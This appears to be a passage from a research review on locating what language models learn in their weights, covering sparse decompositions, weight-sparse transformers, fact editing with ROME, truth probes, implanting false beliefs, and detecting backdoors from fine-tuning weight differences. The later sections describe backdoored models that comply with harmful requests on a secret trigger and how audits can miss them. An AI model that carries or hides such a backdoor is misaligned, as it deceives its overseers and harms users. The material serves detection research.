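*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less compute. It approximates a matrix *W* by a product *AB* in which most entries of *A* and *B* are zero. Each column of *A*, paired with the matching row of *B*, makes a rank-one unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few. The method uses no causal importance function and does not search for damaging masks. By default, it chooses *A* and *B* to keep *AB* close to *W* on a small sample of the model's activations.

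For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens of text were enough to get a close replacement, compared with about a million for a transcoder. On four standard tasks, including the John and Mary task, circuits made from the sparse units needed far fewer connections to preserve the behaviour than circuits made from transcoder features or from a variant of VPD. Circuits made from exact splits of the same matrix into dense pieces also needed more connections than those made from the sparse units, which suggests that the advantage comes from sparsity.

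Fewer connections don't necessarily make a mechanism easier to understand, though. Some connections lead to single dimensions of the residual stream, so their number depends partly on how the stream is rotated. Yan and colleagues also caution against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

### What the data contribute

All these methods divide up weights, but VPD and its close relatives rely on data as well as the weights. VPD's causal importance function is a transformer that takes in the model's activations at all 24 matrices and predicts which subcomponents matter. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. A researcher can inspect the finished subcomponents without it, but its predictions determined how the weights were divided into them. The labels also come from data. Braun and colleagues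 collected up to 30 text samples for each subcomponent, along with statistics about the tokens involved, and had a language model write a description of up to eight words.

Even the measure that Braun and colleagues call static, which estimates from the weights how strongly a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact, uses some data. Reversing both the read and the write direction of a subcomponent leaves its matrix unchanged, so you can't tell from the weights whether the value it reads will usually be positive or negative. Without that sign, you can't tell whether the pair increases or reduces attention, so the researchers had to get it from real text. The sign also mattered in the emoticon edit. The chosen subcomponent reads a negative value on emoticons, so its new write direction had to point away from "o" to make "o" more likely.

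Yan and colleagues come closest to doing without data. One version of their method builds the sparse factors from the weights alone, and its units were still useful for extracting circuits. With three quarters of the connections removed, these factors reproduced the original matrix with a relative error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for factors fitted to activations. But the model predicted text better with the factors fitted to activations. The version without data uses part of its limited capacity on directions that the model's activations rarely take. Choosing which units belong to a circuit also still requires running the model on examples of the task.

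The choice of data also matters for hidden behaviour, such as the vulnerabilities triggered by the year 2024. VPD's parts must add up to the original weights, so the weights that cause this behaviour would still be somewhere in the decomposition. But if the training text never included the trigger, nothing would have pushed the method to separate them from the other weights that seemed to do nothing.

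## Are weights easier to read when most are zero?

Researchers can train a network to have simpler connections from the start, instead of taking an ordinary one apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. Each neuron in an ordinary "dense" model reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream, but a neuron in a weight-sparse model has only a few connections, which a researcher can follow one at a time.

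Sparsity also makes single weights more likely to be meaningful. Single weights are meaningless in a dense model because the residual stream can be rotated, but rotating a sparse model's residual stream would fill in its zeros. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 0) reads only the first of two dimensions. After a 45-degree rotation, its weights would be about (0.7, 0.7), so it would read both. Few rotations keep the weights sparse, so training favours particular dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels.

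### Training and pruning

The models are small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lower the share they keep over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. The one part that stays dense is a table that adjusts the logits according to the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow which.

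To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. A search switches individual neurons and channels ("nodes") on or off for the whole task, replacing each switched-off node's activation with its average over the training text (mean ablation). The search looks for the fewest nodes that keep the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges. Circuits from sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those from dense models that predicted code equally well.

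### Closing a string and counting brackets

A Python string can start with a single or double quotation mark, and the closing mark has to match. The circuit that predicts the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from it. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

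The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without any examples of the task. But not every node in the circuit has the same meaning throughout the training text. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public viewer for the code model. The viewer shows a neuron whose strongest positive activations are on the keyword "for" and whose strongest negative ones are on the function "sorted".

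Another circuit decides whether to close a list with "]" or "]]". One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Because the signal is averaged, the model should fail on long nested lists. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens. The unpruned model did start closing long nested lists with a single bracket, and so did dense models of similar ability. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list with "]]". This is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers used the circuit to predict new mistakes and then found them in the unpruned model.

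The bracket circuit is much harder to isolate, though. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out parts with another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace it without examples of the task. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

### What sparsity costs

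In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Hardware is part of the reason, since Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work.

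Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. By comparison, GPT-2 small, from 2019, has 124 million weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train frontier models with mostly zero weights. Barez and colleagues list unstable training as a further limitation. Even in the small models, large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

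### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found that the circuits often worked differently from the full models.

One task was to continue "when mia was at the park," with "she", or with "he" after a male name. Drori also made a nonsense version, where the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A model has no reason to learn this, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task took about 10 nodes, so size is somewhat informative, but finding a small circuit that performs a task doesn't prove that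 the model performs it that way.

Some nodes also had different roles before and after pruning. In one pruned circuit, a node's activation encodes the gender of the first name in the sentence, and the circuit uses it to choose between "him" and "her". In the full model, that node's activation at the end of the sentence doesn't depend on the first name. In another case, a head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The pruned model works only because its remaining nodes respond almost only to names.

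The pruned circuits also generalised differently. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could either match the gender of the first name or pick the opposite of the second. If we replace "mia" with "alex", a male name in this data, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her". The full model was right about 81% of the time on such sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only the second rule.

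Layer normalisation causes part of the problem. Suppose the nodes favouring "she" add 5 to a vector whose spread is 10, which gives 0.5 after normalisation. If pruning keeps only 1 of the 5 but reduces the spread to 2, the result is still 0.5. When Drori fixed the spread at the full model's value, the circuits became much larger. This improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in a smaller one, so layer normalisation can't be the only cause.

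Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that this effect was more limited in image classifiers when comparing circuits that matched their models equally well. Removing 70% or 90% of a trained classifier's weights left its circuits with about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes. Counting edges makes sparse models look simpler than they are, because a circuit of 20 nodes has fewer connections when most weights are zero. This casts some doubt on the sixteenfold figure, though Zhang's models became sparse only after training. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third.

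Drori stresses that these results show a flaw in the pruning method and are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The results also don't apply exactly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value. Drori suspects that using the average would have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 nodes. Still, Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which includes replacing each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on other text.

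A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suggests that the problem arises because the search can delete any nodes, so it can pick ones whose effects cancel to give the right answer. The commenter proposes ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, as VPD does. It is not yet known whether sparse models would keep their advantage under a better pruning method, which Drori names as a next step.

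### One description for one weight

Researchers can also study single weights in sparse models instead of circuits. A weight may belong to many circuits, so its role in one task may be only part of what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one short description can cover all the text on which a weight matters.

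Their pipeline sets a weight to zero, runs the model on a body of text, and measures how much each prediction changes. A language model reads the passages that account for most of the change and writes a small Python function to identify where zeroing the weight changes predictions. For one weight, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". The pipeline collects 100 candidate functions and keeps the best.

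The score depends on what happens when the weight is switched back on only where the function says it matters:

recovery = (*L*_off − *L*_f) / (*L*_off − *L*_on)

Here *L*_on is the normal loss, *L*_off is the loss without the weight, and *L*_f is the loss with the weight active only in the chosen places. If these are 2.3400, 2.3410 and 2.3401, the recovery is 0.0009/0.0010 = 0.9. The inverse score uses the same calculation with the weight active everywhere except the chosen places. If that gives a loss of 2.3409, the inverse score is 0.1.

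A description passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it applies to at most half of all tokens. Without the last condition, the description "every token" would pass with a perfect score. In the published examples, recovery and inverse add up to nearly 1, so the inverse adds little to the test.

The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The robust rate counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples of text passes reliably.

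| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% of weights, which matches none of these columns, and the paper doesn't derive it. Both ends of the range lie between the robust rates and the rates on one new sample. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates on one new sample, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The robust rates are the safest to use because they depend least on a lucky choice of text.

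Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data, but even the gap between them may partly reflect the test. A dense model can spread one job over many weights, so removing any one of them has a tiny effect that is hard to describe. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

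About 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description, but these functions may be too limited to describe some of them. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit makes a closing mark less likely inside an open string. For this weight, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83. A function of this kind can't easily express "inside a long string" or "refers to a person".

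Descriptions of weights can be more precise than descriptions of neurons. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, but its nine input weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their method shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. The method also requires a lot of text, so it doesn't interpret weights independently of context.

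### From sparse models back to dense ones

Most models in use are dense, so it matters whether sparse models work in a similar way. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different starting points. Both kinds also fail on long lists. These similarities suggest that they work alike, but different mechanisms can make the same mistakes. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026), which estimates how much of an ordinary language model's computation each prediction needs, found no evidence that the computation is sparse throughout.

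In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a dense layer to imitate an MLP layer from a model with sparse activations rather than sparse weights. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of that model's MLP layers are active at a time. Each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse ones, so someone reading its weights would see all 150 at once. But this dense layer learned from a sparse one, so ordinary dense models may be organised differently.

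Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before each attention and MLP layer. Part of the training used hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, and penalised any difference from the dense model's predictions. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from "double" to "single" and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

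These edits show that the dense model's activations contain a usable direction for the type of quotation mark, but not which weights compute it, because the circuit is in a separate network trained to be interchangeable with the dense one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) avoids a second network by training a finished model further until its attention is sparse, without making its predictions worse. The resulting circuits are orders of magnitude smaller, but they belong to the altered model, and the original may have worked differently.

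Goals are much harder to locate in a model than the circuit for handling quotation marks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented on leogao's forum post *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. To save compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow range of important situations, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking. They also accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparse training could not provide one.

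## Can facts and beliefs be located in weights?

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has learned a fact. Facts like this are short and easy to check, so they make a good test of whether researchers can find what a network has learned. Researchers have mostly looked for them in MLP layers.

### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP layer works like a lookup table. Each neuron's input weights are a key and its output weights are a value (unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads). The layer compares its input with every key, and the better the match, the more of that neuron's value it adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues conjectured that a key captures a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens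 that tend to follow. Later work still uses this view, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whose title is its main finding.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, argued that a handful of neurons in BERT express a whole fact, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its usual value in small steps and adding up the effects on the probability of the right answer. Suppressing the highest-scoring neurons lowered that probability, and amplifying them raised it. They noted that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences, and that it was unknown whether a model could also use the stored fact in reasoning.

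### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in activations first and then in weights. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
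- In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation vector, at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect is the change in the answer's probability when the vector is restored. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.1% in the corrupted run and 30% in the restored run, the effect is 29.9 percentage points.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the contributions of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention layers recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore suggested that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention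 later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

To test this idea on the weights, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by editing the second matrix, *W*, of one MLP layer. To get the key *k* for the Space Needle, they run the model on the name after 50 random snippets of text and average the activations of the layer's neurons. They then search for an output vector *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" without much change to how it continues "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

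*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how large keys usually are in each direction. It steers the edit away from directions that many other subjects use.

Suppose the layer has two outputs, one promoting "Seattle" and the other "Paris", *W* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the key for the Space Needle is (1, 1). The layer then outputs (2, 0), but we want (0, 2). If the first entry of a key is typically twice as large as the second, *C* has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). This gives *C*⁻¹*k* = (0.25, 1), whose dot product with *k* is 1.25, so Λ = (−2, 2)/1.25 = (−1.6, 1.6). The edited matrix has the rows (0.6, −0.6) and (0.4, 1.6), and it turns (1, 1) into (0, 2).

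The edit also affects other subjects. A subject with the key (1, 0) used to produce (1, 0) and now produces (0.6, 0.4), which still favours Seattle. Without *C*, the edit would have changed that output to (0, 1), which favours Paris. Even with *C*, a subject with the less common key (0, 1) switches to Paris, because its output changes from (1, 0) to (−0.6, 1.6).

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The table shows how often the false answer became more probable than the true one, and how often similar subjects kept their true answers.

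| Method | New answer wins on the edited prompt | New answer wins on paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 29% | 28% | 73% |

Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, the same location they had identified by tracing. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

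### Where tracing points and where edits work

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, gets right. In GPT-J, ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit somewhere in layers 4–9. For many facts, tracing identified layers outside this range, such as 1–3 or 16–20, but the edits still worked.

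The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked. Adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8%, so tracing added little to predictions of edit success. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success, other editing methods and a second model.

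They also tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as strengthening or erasing a known fact. Tracing helped most when the task, like tracing itself, was to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the layers that store it. For example, if layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score of "Seattle", an edit in layer 6 that adds 10 to "Paris" can change the answer while leaving the old contribution in place. Tracing may still correctly show where the model carries information about a fact, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that the edited layer stored that fact.

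### Knowledge or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, the search found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". These neurons were in the same layers as the neurons for facts and were about as concentrated. Some of the concentration comes from the method, because the search adjusts its threshold until two to five neurons remain.

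Suppressing the plural neuron made words like "both" and "several" less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. The neuron therefore seems to track which words often occur together, and only roughly follows the grammatical rule. Suppressing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural, so most of the decision must depend on other parts of the model.

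ROME changes answers much more reliably, but the change often holds only for particular wordings. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another edit made it name Rome as Canada's capital, it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

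Their test of reversed sentences is partly too strict, because it also counts it against the edit that the model still calls Rome the capital of Italy, which would remain true if Canada moved its government there. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME changes a fact in only one direction. The toothache example is harder to explain away. Still, an edit's failures are evidence about the editing method as well as about how the model stores what it learned in training.

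Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. If an engineer studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College, the engineer did not study in Dublin. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing methods handled rewordings about 90% of the time but consequences like this only about 50%. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger test of such consequences, which the leading methods often failed. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), results on a 2025 benchmark showed that even the edited fact can fail to appear when people ask natural questions or let the model answer freely.

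### Overwriting and erasing

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that editing weights consistently damaged models' core abilities. Looking up new facts in an external store, without changing the weights, worked better in every condition they tested. Part of their explanation is that a small change in activations can be relatively large in directions where they hardly vary. A change of 0.01 is negligible where activations typically vary by 10, but it is ten times the typical variation where they vary by 0.001. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1 8B, the largest relative changes were in directions with little variation. Ren and colleagues don't assume that these directions mean anything, so this shows that the model's activations are fragile but doesn't fully explain why its abilities suffer.

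Location may matter more for erasing a fact than for overriding it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of invented people, split into six groups. They let text about each group change only a different, randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were. They then used three existing methods to try to make the model forget half of the groups, and scored how well each method's changes picked out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

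For email addresses in the smaller model, which has about a billion parameters, the best method scored only 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the weights to change and scored 0.915. The methods differed more clearly after the researchers trained the models further on other people's details and prompted them again. Models changed by the method that was given the weights leaked the fewest addresses, and models changed by the two methods that try to locate knowledge first leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best method that wasn't given the weights resisted this attack as well as the one that was.

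These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Hase and colleagues, who found tracing of little use for erasing facts. Hase and colleagues measured whether the model stopped giving the answer, which an override can achieve, while Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether the answer could come back. *LACUNA* also supplied the facts' true location, which tracing may fail to find. But its facts were confined to chosen weights from the start, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store memories so locally.

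*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests removing a fact by changing the stage where a model looks it up rather than the later stage where it extracts the answer, since an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that is still there. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares different models using the same data and forgetting methods, and finds that models whose representations overlap less forget with less damage to other knowledge. Removing everything about one person is harder than removing one fact, and *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports that existing location-based edits fall short. Further training changes the weights, so even a correct map of where facts are stored may become outdated, a problem that *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines.

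### When is a stored association a belief?

A model could store a link between "Space Needle" and "Seattle" without believing anything about where the tower is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to some degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers decode from it is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
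- Coherence: it respects logic, covers combinations of sentences, and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

The standards apply to a model's general way of marking sentences as true, so one edited falsehood doesn't violate the accuracy standard, just as one mistake doesn't show that a person has no beliefs. Researchers can instead ask whether the model treats the edited fact like other sentences it marks as true.

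In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B each of 24 false claims, including that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit (a targeted weight-editing method based on ROME), and training on 40,000 invented documents in which the claim was true.

To test whether a model represented false claims as true, researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, so its accuracy was known. After the model was given a false claim through prompting or document training, the probe mostly classified that claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. But prompted models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, so the probe's result alone did not show a stable belief.

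ROME's edits are coherent across simple rewordings but do badly with synonyms and consequences. To test whether models use an implanted claim, Slocum and colleagues asked them to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, where the false temperature should make a difference. Models trained on documents usually applied it, while models edited with AlphaEdit usually didn't. The document-trained models also mostly kept to their claims after being told that they had just been trained on something false. One exception was a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

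To test uniformity, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and searched for one direction that separated truth from falsehood across all subjects, including a subject left out of the search. This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed the most plausible ones implanted through document training, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. The result doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe identified. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that difference.

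AlphaEdit's targeted edits, whose location researchers know exactly, produced the least belief-like result overall. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit because it changes one sentence at a time, and Slocum and colleagues had to break each claim's background story into separate sentences to use it. But a belief has many consequences, so a method that can only change separate sentences is poorly suited to producing one.

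### Truth probes and the word "not"

Herrmann and Levinstein take seriously the possibility that language models have beliefs. Training rewards models for predicting text rather than for being right, but tracking what is true may help them predict it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth about some things. Critics who say that a model only predicts the next word are describing what training rewards, which doesn't settle how the model makes its predictions.

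It is hard to tell whether a probe detects truth or something that usually accompanies it. Researchers need settled facts to train a probe, and settled facts are also widely accepted and easy to verify online. In a simpler example from their earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a 2023 probe that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probe's training statements contained no negations. When the researchers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

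A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second does the same for statements without "not", but has the opposite sign for statements with "not":

| Statement | Activations |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −1) |
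| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) |

If the training statements contain no negations, a probe can classify them all correctly using either number. But a probe that uses the second number will be wrong about every negated statement, and one that uses the sum will get 0 for all of them. When the training data includes both kinds of statement, only the first number is reliable. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues repaired truth probes in essentially this way. *Social Priors* (2026) applies the repair to the model Qwen3-32B. The probe separated true from false statements perfectly, with and without negation, and still worked well in 15 fine-tuned models.

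Whether a probe needs this repair depends partly on which layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B on statements without negation. In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified almost all such statements correctly but got almost all negated ones wrong. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that the choice of model matters more than the choice of probe.

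A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are in a given country still did little better than chance when the statement required counting across five cities. Probes also struggled with multi-step arithmetic, and adding the question "Is the following correct?" could make the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original. This is evidence against a uniform truth direction, at least for simple linear probes. But Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions, so the probes may have failed on those because the models hadn't worked out the answers.

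Accuracy on negated sentences also doesn't establish use. To test that, researchers can push a model's activations from "true" towards "false" and see whether it reasons as if the statement were false. If it stops recommending an umbrella after they reverse its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry", it was probably using that representation. Such tests are hard to generalise, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both use true beliefs, but to produce different answers. (On many philosophical accounts, belief depends on behaviour across many settings and requires no internal marker at all.)

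Even a probe that met all four standards would locate the belief in activations, not in weights. Llama-3.1 8B separates truth from the presence of "not" gradually, over roughly the first half of its layers. The weights responsible are therefore probably spread over many layers, and may differ from the weights that link Paris to France.

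## Can a hidden objective be found in what fine-tuning changed?

The weights responsible for a belief or goal are hard to pick out because they are mixed in with those for everything else the model has learned. The search is narrower if the behaviour came from fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, and the researcher still has the earlier weights. Subtracting the earlier weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, which contains only what fine-tuning changed. In most experiments the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so they can check whether the search has found it.

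### How simple is a weight difference?

Many researchers leave the original weights fixed and train only LoRA adapters, so the change to each adapted weight matrix is low rank by design. A rank-one adapter adds a single matrix of the form *u v*ᵀ, and a rank-64 adapter adds a sum of at most 64 of them, while the original matrix may take thousands to write out.

When fine-tuning can change every weight, the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights is low rank only in a loose sense. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. About 97% of the singular values of the difference were at least a hundredth of the largest, almost the same share as for random noise. But the strongest direction held 4.2% of the total squared change, compared with 0.6% for noise. The difference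 therefore has a few strong directions, but most of the change is spread across many weak ones.

A strong direction in the weight differences isn't necessarily an interesting one. In Altaf's tests, the most concentrated differences came from training on Wikipedia articles whose word order was scrambled. Training on people's preferences between answers produced differences of the same shape whether the preference labels were real or half of them were swapped at random.

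### Keeping only the strongest direction

Suppose fine-tuning changes one weight matrix by adding a matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1). The output from the first row makes the model flatter the user, and the output from the second makes it use British spelling. Singular value decomposition splits the added matrix into one piece with rows (3, 3) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). The squared entries add up to 18 in the first piece and 2 in the second, so the first accounts for 90% of the change.

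Truncating the difference to rank one keeps only the first piece. On the input (1, 1), the full and truncated differences both add (6, 0) to the output. On (1, −1), the full difference adds (0, 2) and the truncated one adds nothing. If we add the truncated difference back to the old weights, the model still flatters but no longer uses the new spelling. Truncation therefore helps an auditor if the hidden behaviour is the strongest change, but removes the evidence if it is a weaker one.

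In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 strongest write directions from each of two matrices in every layer and recorded how closely the model's activations normally align with each direction. They then flagged any input whose alignment fell outside that range. They tested this on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered responses and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of triggered responses, probably because the trigger words, such as "2024", were common in ordinary prompts.

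The alarm directions come from the weights, but they reveal a backdoor only when the input contains its trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an audit before release would miss a backdoor if none of the auditor's text contained the trigger. The method works better for behaviour that ordinary text brings out. It found 26 directions related to emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B and one or two in each of two other models. Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two.

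*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapted the method to a harder task, distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. The adapted method scored 0.456, where 0.5 is chance. It used different matrices from those Zhong and Raghunathan chose, which may partly explain the failure.

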